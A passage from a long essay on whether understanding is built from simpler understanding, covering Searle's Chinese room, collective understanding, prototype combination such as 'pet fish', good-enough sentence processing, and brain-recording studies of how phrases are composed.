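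Dennett's proposal suggests what Searle calls the systems reply. The man in the room does the processor's job, and nobody expects the processor to understand the story. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system couldn't understand it either.

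This last step is weak because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A person's kidney weighs less than a kilogram, for example, but the person doesn't. So the memorised system might understand Chinese even if the man, asked in English, truthfully says that he doesn't.

Searle considered a version of this idea in which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He argued that the English subsystem knows the story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Our only reason for crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough.

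Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands, but he also assumes what he needs to prove when he describes the Chinese subsystem. To match a native speaker on every story, the rules would have to keep track of who ordered what, whether it was edible and what customers do when it isn't. The question is whether keeping track of all this by rules about shapes could amount to knowing what a story is about.

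Searle's argument is compatible with the view that something that understands can be made of parts that understand less. He held that certain brain processes are sufficient for understanding, and that only a machine with the causal powers of a brain could think. If no single brain cell understands English, he must accept that parts that don't understand English can make up a person who does. He denied only that a program by itself determines the right kind of parts.

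The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also separates the claim that conversation is an inadequate test of understanding from the broader claim that human minds aren't information-processing systems. One can accept the first and reject the second, because some programs might give good answers without understanding while others understand. The argument is now central to disputes about large language models. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes people who think these models have passed Turing's test of conversation but lack intelligence, in line with Searle's argument. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* instead presents the models as a refutation of the argument. Better answers alone can't refute it, since Searle allowed for perfect answers from the start, so any evidence against him has to come from how the models produce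 their answers.

### Children, chemists and angels

In *Meaningful*, a short dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, two children read an AI's sentence about boys splashing each other with water. One is impressed that the AI understands what water is. The other replies that it understands only relationships between words and doesn't know what water looks like or how it feels to be wet.

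Two chemists overhear the children. One says that the children don't understand water either, because they don't know it is made of hydrogen and oxygen. They know only that a certain clear, shiny look goes with a certain cold, wet feeling. Two angels then make the same complaint about the chemists, who know how their models relate to what they observe but have no concept of what lies beneath. Above them all, God admires the pretty patterns produced by "that cellular automaton".

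Each observer says that the one below doesn't understand because it knows only how some things go together, not what they really are. If this reason counts against the AI, it also counts against the children and the chemists. So either nobody except God understands water, or the reason is a bad one. In the comments, Alexander says he believes in correlating one thing with another, but not in "grounding" one in another that is the Real Thing. Language, sensations and chemistry are forms of knowledge that match up in certain ways, and none of them gives the others their meaning.

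This supports Dennett's claim that there is no threshold at which true comprehension begins. It also undermines one popular reason for saying that language models can't understand, though it doesn't show that they do. One of the angels says it isn't claiming that humans know what anything means, and a sceptic could accept the whole dialogue and conclude that understanding is much rarer than we thought.

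Searle also has an answer that doesn't depend on any ultimate level. He understood English stories but not Chinese ones, and he could tell the difference without knowing any chemistry. The dialogue would have to show that this difference, too, is only a matter of having more correlations. Alexander could reply that it is, since Searle can connect the word "hamburger" with the sight, smell and price of hamburgers but can't do this with the Chinese symbols.

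The dialogue also leaves open whether understanding is made of parts. A chemist usually knows what a child knows about water and also knows about molecules, but the child isn't part of the chemist, and the language model isn't part of the child. The levels in the dialogue differ in what each observer knows, whereas Dennett's levels are nested inside one another.

### Words that fit only whole animals

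The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to saying that the parts of a system understand, whereas Searle doubted that the whole does. In their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, they argued that words like "believes", "decides" and "understands" apply to a living human being or animal, not to its brain or parts of its brain. They called applying such words to the parts the mereological fallacy, from the Greek for "part". They were following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see, hear or be conscious.

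Bennett and Hacker accept that we need working brains to think. Their point concerns what would make it true that something believes or understands. We find out what people believe from what they say and do, and a brain doesn't say or do anything of this kind. According to Balderas Rosas's *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (2014), they do allow scientists to apply psychological words to brains in other ways, for example as metaphors or by explicit analogy.

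Dennett replied that some parts of the brain do things very like deciding or believing, and that he applied the words to them in an attenuated sense. Research has to establish whether the likeness is close enough. Bennett and Hacker accepted analogies but rejected the attenuated sense, because the brain can't display the behaviour that gives the words their meaning.

Balderas Rosas thinks this leaves Dennett with a dilemma. He commits the fallacy if he uses psychological words for the parts, but without them he can't begin his explanation, which starts by giving each part a job such as remembering or evaluating. She argues that he can escape it because the words are provisional labels for functions. A scientist who says that one part of the brain "recognises" faces is stating a task that some mechanism must perform, and can drop the word after finding the mechanism.

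This seems a good defence of Dennett's method, but it creates a problem for the claim that understanding is made up of simpler understandings. If "understands" is only a label that scientists will eventually drop, then the parts don't literally understand anything. Understanding may still depend on how the parts work together, but it would not be made of smaller amounts of understanding.

A psychological description can fit a whole system without fitting any of its parts. Dennett gives the example of a chess program that, according to a designer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". No rule in the program mentioned this. The tendency came from the way all the rules interacted.

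### Members who each understand one part

Bennett and Hacker's objection doesn't apply to groups of people, because the parts of a group are whole human beings, who clearly understand things. Suppose three people are designing a footbridge. Ana knows about the deck, Ben about the foundations and Carla about the costs. Someone asks what would happen if they made the deck of concrete instead of timber. Ana works out that the bridge would be forty tonnes heavier, Ben that it would then need two more piles, and Carla that the piles would add £90,000.

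If the three had only handed in separate reports, the answer might have followed from what they wrote, but nobody would have worked it out. They would have been like Jones with his bank balance. Once they pass their results along, the team can answer a question that no member could have answered alone. But if they pass along only the numbers, Carla still can't say why a concrete deck needs more piles, and Ana doesn't know what a pile costs. The team may seem to understand the bridge even though no member does.

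Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, offers a way to decide such cases. He thinks that to understand something is to have enough of the relevant abilities, such as explaining it in different words, correcting mistakes, and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Somebody who has memorised a few answers will lack most of them. A group can have such abilities too, but we have to ask whether they belong to the group or only to some of its members. He compares three imaginary groups that sit the same exam and do equally well:

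- In the Composite Class, people chosen at random take turns to fill in their own answers. The result is a patchwork, and nothing is gained by treating the class as one thinker.
- In the Summative Class, the members write down whatever most of them agree on. The answers fit together, but we can explain them just as easily by what most members believe.
- On the Expert Planet, every citizen plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet answers exactly as the expert would, although no citizen need know anything about the subject.

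Delarivière credits only the Expert Planet with an understanding of its own. We can predict its answers by treating it as having beliefs and aims, and there is no simple way to translate those beliefs into anything its citizens think. When such a translation is easy, talk about a group is just shorthand for talk about its members. For example, if one member thinks that 3 + 2 is 4, another thinks it is 6, and the group takes the average, the group gets the right answer although neither member does. He doesn't credit the group with a thought of its own in this case, because the averaging fully explains its answer.

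By this standard the bridge team is a borderline case. Saying that the team understands is probably shorthand for what its members understand, because we can trace each step of its answer to Ana, Ben or Carla. If they had argued for months and revised each other's designs until nobody could say whose idea was whose, there would be more reason to credit the team itself with understanding. Delarivière compares this with making a novel from every other sentence of existing books. Each sentence would have its own author, but the character of the whole would come from the person who selected them. He doesn't claim that any real group qualifies.

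His account is awkward for the make-up version. The planet is his clearest case of group understanding, but its citizens contribute only by passing on signals, and what they themselves understand makes no difference. When the members' own understanding is enough to explain the case, as in the Summative Class, he sees no need to speak of the group's understanding. A team whose understanding is made of its members' lesser understanding would have to lie between these extremes, and he leaves such cases largely unsettled.

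One can also question his standard, because it makes the answer depend on how hard it is to explain the group through its members. A group could lose its understanding because a sociologist found a simple description of it, even though nothing in the group had changed. The Expert Planet also resembles the Chinese room, with billions of people doing what Searle imagined doing alone. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar case, a whole nation acting as a brain, to argue that being organised like a mind is not enough for having one. Delarivière replies that anyone who credits the expert with understanding, but not the planet, needs to say what the relevant difference is. Searle would say it is the biology of the brain, which brings back the disagreement about whether the right abilities are enough.

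### Turning inputs into outputs

Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, whose example of Bob and his car's safety system illustrated the make-up version earlier, try to avoid this disagreement by leaving the judgement to whoever is assessing the subject, their verifier. In symbols, Zhang and colleagues characterise a subject's understanding of an object $O$, in the view of a verifier $V$, by the set

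$$S = \{(\vec{I}, I_{\text{out}}) : \vec{I} \in S_V^*\}$$

Here $S_V^*$ contains all the lists of inputs that the verifier considers relevant to $O$, and $I_{\text{out}}$ is what the subject produces from the list $\vec{I}$. If $O$ is apples, the inputs might include a question about cooking them, the sound of someone biting into one and a glass of apple juice. A text-only language model may answer the question well but can't taste the juice.

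The verifier can be wrong. Someone who can't tell English from French might watch a model handle French sentences and conclude that it understands English. The three authors acknowledge that their definition doesn't specify how good the outputs must be. It is a framework for describing cases, and a reader who wants an objective theory of understanding has to add that criterion.

Their main tool for looking inside a subject is the catalyst, which is anything that, when added to the inputs, changes the outputs in a way the verifier prefers. Suppose someone wants to know whether any route through ten towns is shorter than 500 kilometres. There are 1,814,400 possible routes, counting a route and its reverse as one. Someone given a route of 480 kilometres only has to add up nine distances to see that the answer is yes, so the route is a catalyst. Explanations, scientific theories, notes and a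 tidy desk can also be catalysts.

The example also shows how loose the notion is. The person with the route can answer the question about 500 kilometres but might know nothing about finding short routes. A verifier will see an improvement in understanding if they ask only that question, but not if they change the distances.

Zhang and colleagues divide a subject into inner catalysts and a "primitive subject" that uses them. Suppose Alice remembers a piece of physics with a mnemonic, and David has the same mnemonic in a notebook. We can treat Alice's memory as a catalyst that she carries with her, or treat David and his notebook as a single subject. Similarly, we can divide a neural network into its architecture, its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the computer that runs it, and ask what would happen if one of them improved. On this account, learning is turning inputs into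 better inner catalysts, as when Alice reads a textbook and remembers what she read.

The same situation can be divided in several ways. We can say that Bob uses the safety system and the car to drive safely, that the safety system uses Bob and the car, or that the car uses the other two. Zhang and colleagues allow all three because each draws attention to something different. They also admit that some inner catalysts may be our own invention, since a person's knowledge of the sky, for example, is usually not stored as a separate, removable item.

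Although they call it "understanding as composability", this is not a theory of how understanding is built from simpler understanding. They use "composition" so broadly that a person who reads a question and recites a memorised answer has composed that answer, and they suggest that we could even regard the universe as composing its present state into its next one. Everything has a set $S$, whether it works out its answers from parts or looks them up in a list, just as even an arbitrary list of French sentences and their meanings satisfied the equation for compositionality.

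Their framework is therefore neutral about the constitution and processing versions. It bears more on the make-up version, because it suits tests like switching off Bob's safety system. If a part makes the outputs better in many situations, that is a reason to count it as contributing to the understanding of the whole. But a part can contribute without having a smaller share of that understanding. Disabling the power supply would ruin every output, even though the power supply doesn't understand any physics. To find out what a part contributes, researchers have to learn what it does with the information it receives, which they can examine directly in language models.

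## How people understand phrases and sentences: behaviour and brain recordings

Anyone who knows what pets and fish are can understand "pet fish". Most people also know that a typical pet fish is small and colourful and lives in a tank, which isn't true of typical pets or fish. Psychologists have studied phrases like this since the early 1980s to find out how people get from the parts to the whole. Other researchers have timed people as they read sentences, asked them what the sentences meant, or recorded their brain activity. Most of this work bears on the processing version of the hypothesis, in which people work out the meaning of the whole from its parts each time.

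### Pet fish

People agree that robins are more typical birds than penguins. Many psychologists explain such judgements by proposing that the mind represents a category as a prototype, a set of features its members tend to have, and classifies things by their similarity to it.

In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith asked how prototypes could combine. A guppy is a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, yet it seems to be an excellent example of a pet fish. Under the usual logic of degrees, this is impossible, because nothing can be a better example of "A and B" than it is of A. If a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish, it can score at most 0.3 as a pet fish.

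Osherson and Smith also argued against every rule that works only from the scores for the separate words. A shape halfway between a circle and a square can be as good a circle as it is a square, so any such rule must give it the same score for "round circle" as for "round square". But the shape is a much better round square than round circle.

The "guppy problem" is named after an example that didn't show the effect when psychologists tested it. Hampton and Jönsson (2012), in *Typicality and Compositionality*, mention three experiments in which people rated neither guppies nor goldfish as more typical of pet fish than of fish. Many other examples do show the effect.

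Fodor and Lepore use the problem to argue against prototypes in general. In *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996), they argue that concepts must be compositional, since otherwise we couldn't explain why people can think indefinitely many new thoughts. Prototypes aren't compositional, so they conclude that concepts can't be prototypes. They consider this "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets". They also point out that many complex concepts, such as not being a cat, seem to have no prototype.

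The psychologist James Hampton took the opposite lesson from his experiments. He gave 36 people a list of 43 activities and asked them which were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, they had to pick out the "sports which are games" or the "games which are sports". If people combined the two categories logically, they would accept only activities they had put in both. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, reports that they also accepted 25% of the games they had said weren't sports, and 54% of the sports they had said weren't games. They rejected only 11% of the activities they had put in both categories, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

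Other phrases gave similar results. People seldom call a horse a vehicle, but they often call it a vehicle that is not a machine. In one study, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and only half called it a vegetable, but 90% said it was either a fruit or a vegetable.

Hampton's explanation is that people pool the features of the two categories. Suppose that the typical features of a sport are exercise, training and physical skill, that those of a game are rules, competition and fun, and that two out of three are enough to belong to either category. Chess has all three features of a game but only one of a sport, training, so it is a game and not a sport. The pooled category has six features, so by the same proportion four should be enough. Chess has four, so it counts as a sport which is a game.

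People who reason like this break a rule of logic, but they still build the whole from its parts. Hampton found that, across several pairs of categories, how well something fitted each category accounted for about 93% of the variation in how well people thought it fitted the combination.

The features that people add or drop are harder to explain. People say that pet birds live in cages and can talk, though they don't say this of pets or of birds. Pets are warm and cuddly and fish are cold and slimy, so people have to drop one pair of features when they think of pet fish. They make these changes using experience, such as visits to pet shops, and their sense of which features go together. Hampton and Jönsson therefore accept that prototypes aren't compositional in the strict sense. They propose that the content of a complex concept depends on its parts, how they are combined and general knowledge.

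This amendment is risky because a theory that can appeal to general knowledge could explain almost any result. Hampton and Jönsson reply that their theory still makes predictions that experiments support. Del Pinal wants prototypes to be part of word meaning without weakening compositionality so much. In *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, he accepts that experiments regularly find phrases with features that seem to come from neither word.

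Knowing about cages may also not be part of understanding "pet bird", since someone who has never seen a pet bird can understand the phrase. Fodor held that combining the two concepts yields only the thought of something that is both a pet and a bird, and that we add everything else afterwards from what we know. Hampton's results are compatible with this, but if Fodor is right, we need a separate explanation of why people who have the thought of something that is both a sport and a game include chess while denying that it is a sport.

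### Baby Peruvian ducks

If people build "baby ducks" from the prototype of a duck, they should expect baby ducks to have webbed feet unless they know otherwise. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don’t even make good defaults*, tested this by asking people how likely various sentences were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 10. Some sentences had a plain noun. Others added a typical adjective, an unusual one or two unusual ones, which the researchers had chosen to be irrelevant to the feature in question. Jönsson and Hampton (2012), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, repeated the experiment with the same sentences and 29 students. The average ratings were:

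| Example | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

Connolly and colleagues concluded that people don't simply carry over the typical features of a noun when an adjective comes before it. They thought people were right not to, since all we can be sure of about a Lithuanian strawberry is that it is a strawberry and has something to do with Lithuania.

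In both experiments, however, nobody saw two versions of the same sentence. Jönsson and Hampton therefore showed 40 other students the plain and modified sentences side by side, and asked which was more likely to be true or whether they were equally likely. The students chose "equally likely" 69% of the time for typical adjectives, 62% for unusual ones and 60% for pairs of unusual ones. When they chose one sentence, it was nearly always the plain one.

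Jönsson and Hampton then surprised the students by asking them to justify their preferences. Some thought it odd to mention the adjective at all. One said that since all penguins are flightless, you should "just say penguins live in cold climates". Others saw a connection the researchers had missed, for example that a catfish ready for eating may have lost its whiskers. Students explained only about 7% of all their choices involving unusual adjectives by saying they were unsure about such an unfamiliar thing.

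This suggests that people usually carry the features over. The ratings also support this, because features that scored higher for the plain noun tended to score higher after an unusual adjective too (correlation about 0.4). Neither result is conclusive. The three options in the second experiment were too coarse to pick up small differences in confidence, and Jönsson and Hampton admit that their findings are entirely consistent with Fodor's view that people combine the bare concepts and only then consult what they know.

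*On prototypes as defaults* (2007) gives a better argument, based on a mistake that people make even with the word "all". People who think one statement is more likely than the other tend to choose "All strawberries have seeds" over "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds". But the first cannot be more likely than the second, because Lithuanian strawberries are strawberries. The mistake is easy to explain if people judge by similarity to a typical strawberry. Someone who combines the concepts logically has no reason to make it, though Fodor could again attribute it to a later stage of reasoning.

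### Good enough

Combining concepts is one way understanding can go beyond the words and the grammar. Readers also sometimes end up with an interpretation that the grammar rules out. Most people who read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" at normal speed first take the deer to be what the man hunted, then reach "ran" and find that it has no subject. To repair the sentence, they have to make the deer the subject of "ran", so the sentence no longer says what the man hunted.

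Linguists call sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" garden-path sentences. They had generally assumed that readers either fully correct their first misreading or fail to understand the sentence. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* by asking readers questions afterwards. Readers often said correctly that the deer ran into the woods, but also said that the man hunted the deer, which the sentence does not say.

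This might just be a sensible guess, since a man who is hunting while a deer runs away may well be hunting the deer. Christianson and colleagues therefore also used verbs such as "dress" and "bathe". In "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", the only grammatical reading is that Anna dressed herself, but readers still often said that she dressed the baby. The researchers concluded that people often settle for a "good enough" interpretation instead of working out the whole structure.

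Asking readers whether Anna dressed the baby could itself suggest that she did. Other researchers avoided this by having people paraphrase the sentences, and the paraphrases still showed only partly repaired interpretations. *Younger and Older Adults' "Good-Enough" Interpretations of Garden-Path Sentences* (Christianson, Williams and colleagues, 2006) reports three further experiments, in which older adults were more likely than younger ones to accept the wrong reading of sentences with verbs like "hunted". This may be because a full repair takes more working memory than some readers have available.

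Fernanda Ferreira, a psycholinguist who worked on all these studies, has found similar mistakes in sentences without a garden path. When people heard "The dog was bitten by the man" and had to say who did the biting, some said the dog. They seem to have relied on what usually happens between dogs and men, or on a habit of assuming that the first noun does the action.

*Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) suggests that these people do work out the right meaning from the parts, but go on believing the wrong one because they haven't discarded it. The researchers tracked readers' eyes as they read garden path sentences that continued with words like "himself", which make sense only if the reader has built the correct structure. Readers slowed down when the word's gender was wrong for that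 structure, so they must have built it. But the wrong interpretation still interfered when they read the next sentence.

That makes the processing version defensible for garden-path sentences, but only in a weak form, where working out the whole from the parts is one of several processes. It doesn't help the constitution version with occurrent understanding, because these readers know every word and every rule and still think that Anna dressed the baby. A defender can say that they were equipped to understand the sentence correctly, but that is dispositional understanding.

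### Trains, peanuts and funnels

If people first work out what a sentence means and then compare it with what they know, brain recordings might show the first step happening before the second. Researchers usually look for this with electrodes on the scalp, which pick up tiny changes in voltage. When they average the recordings from many sentences, they see a regular pattern after each word. Part of this pattern is a negative wave called the N400 because it peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it in 1980 using sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks". The wave gets larger the worse a word fits what came before.

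In 2004 Peter Hagoort and his colleagues used the N400 to compare falsehood with nonsense. Thirty Dutch people read sentences that appeared one word every 600 milliseconds. One sentence said that Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded, which Dutch people knew to be true. Another version said they are white, which makes sense but is false. A third said they are sour, which is nonsense because trains don't have a taste. There were forty sentences of each type.

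Both "sour" and "white" produced a larger N400 than "yellow". The effect started at about the same time for both words, around 300 milliseconds after the word appeared, and peaked at the same time. It was only slightly larger for "sour". If readers settled the meaning before checking the facts, "sour" should have caused trouble earlier than "white". Brain scans with the same sentences showed extra activity for both words in the same area of the left frontal lobe. The brain's electrical rhythms did differ. Words that made the sentence false came with a burst of fast rhythms, and words that made it nonsensical came with stronger slow ones, though these differences probably appeared after the N400 had begun.

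Since the three versions used different words, Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) ran a similar experiment that kept the critical word the same, for example by describing either ladybirds or journeys as stripy. Their findings agreed with Hagoort's.

Stories can have an equally fast effect. In Van Berkum, Hagoort and Brown (1999), *Semantic integration in sentences and discourse*, people read that Jane told her brother he was exceptionally slow. The sentence makes sense by itself, but in the story the brother had been very quick. "Slow" then produced a large N400, which disappeared when people read the sentence without the story. Jos van Berkum later found that who is speaking can have a similar effect, for example when people heard a sentence about drinking wine before bed in a young child's voice.

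Mante Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) went further and tried to make nonsensical sentences easy to understand. Dutch listeners heard a short story about a peanut that sang and danced because it had met a girl it liked. After that, "the peanut was in love" produced a smaller N400 than "the peanut was salted", even though real peanuts are often salted. In another story, a woman comforted a depressed clock. "Comforted the clock" produced a clear N400 by itself, but not in the story. Nieuwland and Van Berkum concluded that listeners don't begin by working out a meaning that ignores the context.

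Similar things happen with ordinary objects, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on listeners pretending that an object is a person, as they might have done with the cartoon peanut. In another experiment, reading that a woman used a funnel to hang up her coat produced a larger N400 than reading that she used it to pour water. When the story had mentioned that the funnel was glued to the wall and that she needed somewhere to hang her coat, pouring water produced the larger N400.

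These results count strongly against the idea that we work out a sentence's literal meaning before using any other information. In *Semantic Unification*, Hagoort, Baggio and Willems estimated that combining a word's meaning with the rest takes no more than half a second, and found that facts about the world, the speaker and the surrounding story all take effect within that time. But the N400 may not measure combination. Some researchers think it reflects how easily we retrieve a word's meaning from memory. For Dutch readers, "trains" may have made "yellow" easier to retrieve than "white" before they had combined any meanings.

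A 1983 experiment by Ira Fischler and colleagues supports this suspicion. "A robin is not a bird" is false and "A robin is not a tree" is true, yet "tree" produced the larger N400, as though "not" weren't there. If the N400 tracked whether the whole sentence made sense or was true, "bird" should have produced the larger one. Nieuwland and the neuroscientist Gina Kuperberg later showed that "not" does affect the N400 when there is a good reason to use it, as in "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous". So the N400 can reflect the meaning of a whole phrase, but we can't assume that it always does.

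### What a compositional account has to pay

Baggio, van Lambalgen and Hagoort accept that a compositional theory can accommodate these results. The simplest way is to say, as with Pia's painted leaves, that the story changes what "peanut" contributes, so that it stands for a creature with feelings, while the rule for combining the words stays the same.

They point out that storing the extra meanings takes up memory, as it did with "flat", and that nobody has a stored meaning of "funnel" in which it is a coat hook. If people instead create these meanings when they need them, then much of understanding happens before the words combine, and a theory of how words combine leaves it out.

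To make a prediction, the theory must also specify in advance which stories can change the meanings of which words, for instance that a peanut can have feelings after the reader has seen it sing. The claim that understanding is built from simpler understandings needs a similar limit if understanding the story counts as one of the simpler ones.

### Brain activity that grows with the phrase

N400 studies mostly look at what happens when a word doesn't fit its context. Researchers can also look for brain activity that increases as people combine words into ordinary phrases.

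Christophe Pallier, Anne-Dominique Devauchelle and Stanislas Dehaene (2011) scanned people while they read twelve-word sequences that differed only in the size of their phrases. In one condition the words were unrelated. In others they formed six phrases of two words, four of three, three of four or two of six, and in the last they made a single sentence. Activity in several areas on the left side of the brain rose with the size of the phrases.

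The three researchers repeated this with made-up words, keeping the grammatical words and endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Activity in some frontal and rear temporal areas still rose with the size of the phrase. In other areas, including the front tip of the temporal lobe, it rose with phrase size only when the words were real. The natural interpretation is that the first group deals with grammatical structure and the second with what phrases mean. In several areas the response to the longest phrases also came later, as expected if building them takes time.

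Douglas Bemis and Liina Pylkkänen (2011) studied the smallest possible case, a two-word phrase. They measured the magnetic fields of volunteers' brains as the volunteers read the word "boat" after "red", after a string of consonants such as "xkq", or after another noun in a list, as in "cup, boat". Only "red boat" gives readers anything to combine. It produced more activity than the other two near the front of the left temporal lobe about 225 milliseconds after "boat" appeared, and at the bottom of the frontal lobe at about 400 milliseconds.

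Later experiments suggested that the first of these effects may not be a general sign of combining words. It was stronger for "boat" than for more specific nouns such as "canoe", and number words didn't produce it, although "two boats" combines words just as "red boat" does. Perhaps this part of the brain helps to make a concept more specific and does not carry out every combination. The effect may also be hard to reproduce. In 2021 Arnold Kochari and colleagues looked for it with Dutch phrases and didn't find it, although the same recordings showed a well-known effect of single words.

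Scanners and magnetic recordings average over large groups of cells. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2016) recorded more directly, from electrodes that surgeons had placed on the brains of six people with epilepsy. The patients read eight-word sentences one word at a time. At many of the electrodes over language areas, activity rose steadily from the first word to the last. The rise did not occur with lists of nonsense words, which are harder to remember, so effort or memory can't explain it. Lists of real words and Jabberwocky sentences produced smaller increases than real sentences did.

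This looks very much like something accumulating as the sentence goes on, but it doesn't show that the brain is working through the grammar of the whole sentence. In 2020 Francis Mollica, Fedorenko and others scrambled sentences by swapping neighbouring words a few times. People's language areas responded as strongly to the scrambled sentences as to the originals, and the response fell only when the scrambling put words that belong together far apart. The activity may therefore reflect attempts to combine nearby words into something sensible, which would fit the finding that some people think the dog bit the man.

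### Who did what to whom

Bigger phrases produce more activity, but we can learn little from this about what the brain has built. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same words and grammar, so they should produce about the same amount of activity. To find out whether the brain distinguishes them, researchers have to look at the pattern of activity, not just its strength.

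Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene (2015) trained a computer program to tell apart sentences such as "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck" from fine-grained patterns in people's brain scans. The program did better than chance using an area in the middle of the upper left temporal lobe, and it treated active sentences and their passive equivalents alike. The area's pattern also predicted how another part of the brain, the amygdala, responded to emotional sentences. The amygdala responds more strongly to a sentence about a grandfather kicking a baby than to one about a baby kicking a grandfather, so it must receive information about who did what.

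Frankland and Greene's second experiment used several nouns and verbs in every combination. The pattern in one small part of the area carried information about who performed the action, and the pattern in a neighbouring part carried information about whom it was done to. They compare these parts to the registers of a computer, which hold different values at different times but keep the same role. For "the dog chased the cat", the first register would hold "dog" and the second would hold "cat".

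This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind would need. Their imagined network couldn't represent who loved whom when there were two couples. A brain with separate registers for the one who acts and the one acted upon could avoid some of that confusion. The experiment doesn't show that the brain can handle two couples at once, because each sentence described a single simple event. The scans also don't show that a particular pattern is the sentence's meaning, or that the brain extracts information from the pattern the way the computer program does. The link with the amygdala makes it more likely that other areas use the information, but it is a correlation.

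In 2025 Laura Gwilliams, Jean-Rémi King and colleagues published a study of how the brain avoids mixing up successive words in natural speech. They made magnetic recordings of brain activity in 21 people listening to two hours of short stories. From these they could reconstruct, moment by moment, features of the speech at several levels, from individual sounds through words to grammar and meaning. The brain maintained information at all these levels at the same time, and at higher levels for longer. The pattern of activity carrying each piece of information also kept changing, so the brain could process a new word without losing the last.

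These results support a version of the processing hypothesis in which the levels overlap, so that listeners start on the words before they finish the sounds, and on the sentence before they finish the words. But Gwilliams and King traced features they had defined beforehand, and reconstructing a feature from brain activity doesn't show that listeners use it to work out the next one.

### Remembering a phrase or working it out

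The processing version is most doubtful for phrases that people already know. David Swinney and Anne Cutler (1979) asked people to decide as quickly as possible whether a string of words was a meaningful English phrase. They were faster with idioms such as "break the ice" than with ordinary phrases such as "break the cup". If people tried the literal meaning first and turned to the idiomatic one only when that failed, they should have been slower with idioms.

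The same may be true of phrases that aren't idioms. Inbal Arnon and Neal Snider (2010) found that people recognise "don't have to worry" faster than "don't have to wait". The individual words are about equally common, but the first phrase is more common as a whole. Perhaps people remember it as a unit, like "better late than never". Or they may have had more practice at putting those words together, just as someone who adds 7 and 5 every day gets faster at it while still doing the addition. We can't tell which explanation is right from reaction times alone.

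You can begin an activity, but a memo is an object, so someone who reads "The secretary began the memo" has to supply an activity such as typing or reading. Brian McElree and colleagues (2001) found that people read such sentences more slowly than sentences like "The secretary typed the memo". We should expect this slowdown if readers combine the words as they go and have to add something that neither "began" nor "memo" provides. A reader who went straight to a plausible overall message would have less reason to slow down.

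Baggio, van Lambalgen and Hagoort have looked for similar extra processing when readers have to revise the meaning they have built. Their example is "The girl was writing a letter when her friend spilled coffee on the tablecloth". Readers assume that the girl will finish the letter. If the coffee lands on the paper instead, they have to give up that assumption. In recordings from Dutch readers, the second version produced a long-lasting negative voltage towards the front of the head, distinct from an N400. It was larger in people who more often concluded that the girl hadn't finished. The three hoped that this type of brain response would distinguish recomputing the meaning of "resemble" from retrieving another one. Retrieving a ready-made meaning of "was writing" would not obviously explain the response, since the coffee comes after the verb.

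Together with the rising activity in Fedorenko's patients, this is good evidence that people assemble at least some sentences from their parts as they read. It also rules out a simple account of processing in which the parts are only words, the order is fixed, and nothing else contributes until the end.

### Why these experiments can't settle the constitution version

Even a perfect recording of a reader's brain during "Dogs bark" would not show when understanding begins. Horwich could say that it shows the reader working out how the words combine, while Fodor and Lepore could say that it shows the reader inferring the sentence's meaning from its words and structure. Both sides expect activity to rise with the length of the sentence and difficult sentences to take longer. They disagree about whether the reader had already understood the sentence once the words and their arrangement were in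 place.

One could try to settle it by finding two stages in the recordings, an early one for the arrangement and a later one for the meaning. Bemis and Pylkkänen suggested something like this for the two areas that responded to "red boat". But Horwich could reply that in the later stage readers are using their understanding, for example to picture a boat or get ready to answer a question. To show otherwise, we would need an independent reason to say that readers who had completed only the early stage didn't yet understand the phrase. The obvious reason is that they couldn't answer questions about it, draw conclusions from it or recognise a red boat, but Horwich and Pietroski's original disagreement was about whether understanding requires those abilities.

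Garden-path sentences are a harder case for Horwich, because we can ask questions to check both whether readers understand the parts and whether they understand the whole. The reader who thinks that Anna dressed the baby knows what "dressed" means and would apply the rule correctly on another occasion. Horwich can reply that this reader hasn't grasped how the words combine *in this sentence*, and so lacks part of what understanding consists of. But as with Poincaré's reader, this saves the view only by letting "how they combine" cover whatever leads to the right interpretation, and then no reader could be a counterexample.

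## Whether people learn complex understanding from simpler understanding

Schools teach simple things first, so the order in which children usually learn doesn't show whether a harder skill depends on an easier one. In 1962 the American psychologist Robert Gagné proposed a way to test whether it does.

### Gagné's learning hierarchies

Gagné started with the skill a lesson was meant to teach and asked what a pupil would already need to be able to do to learn it from instructions alone. He then asked the same about each of those skills, until he reached things the pupils could already do. He called the result a learning hierarchy.

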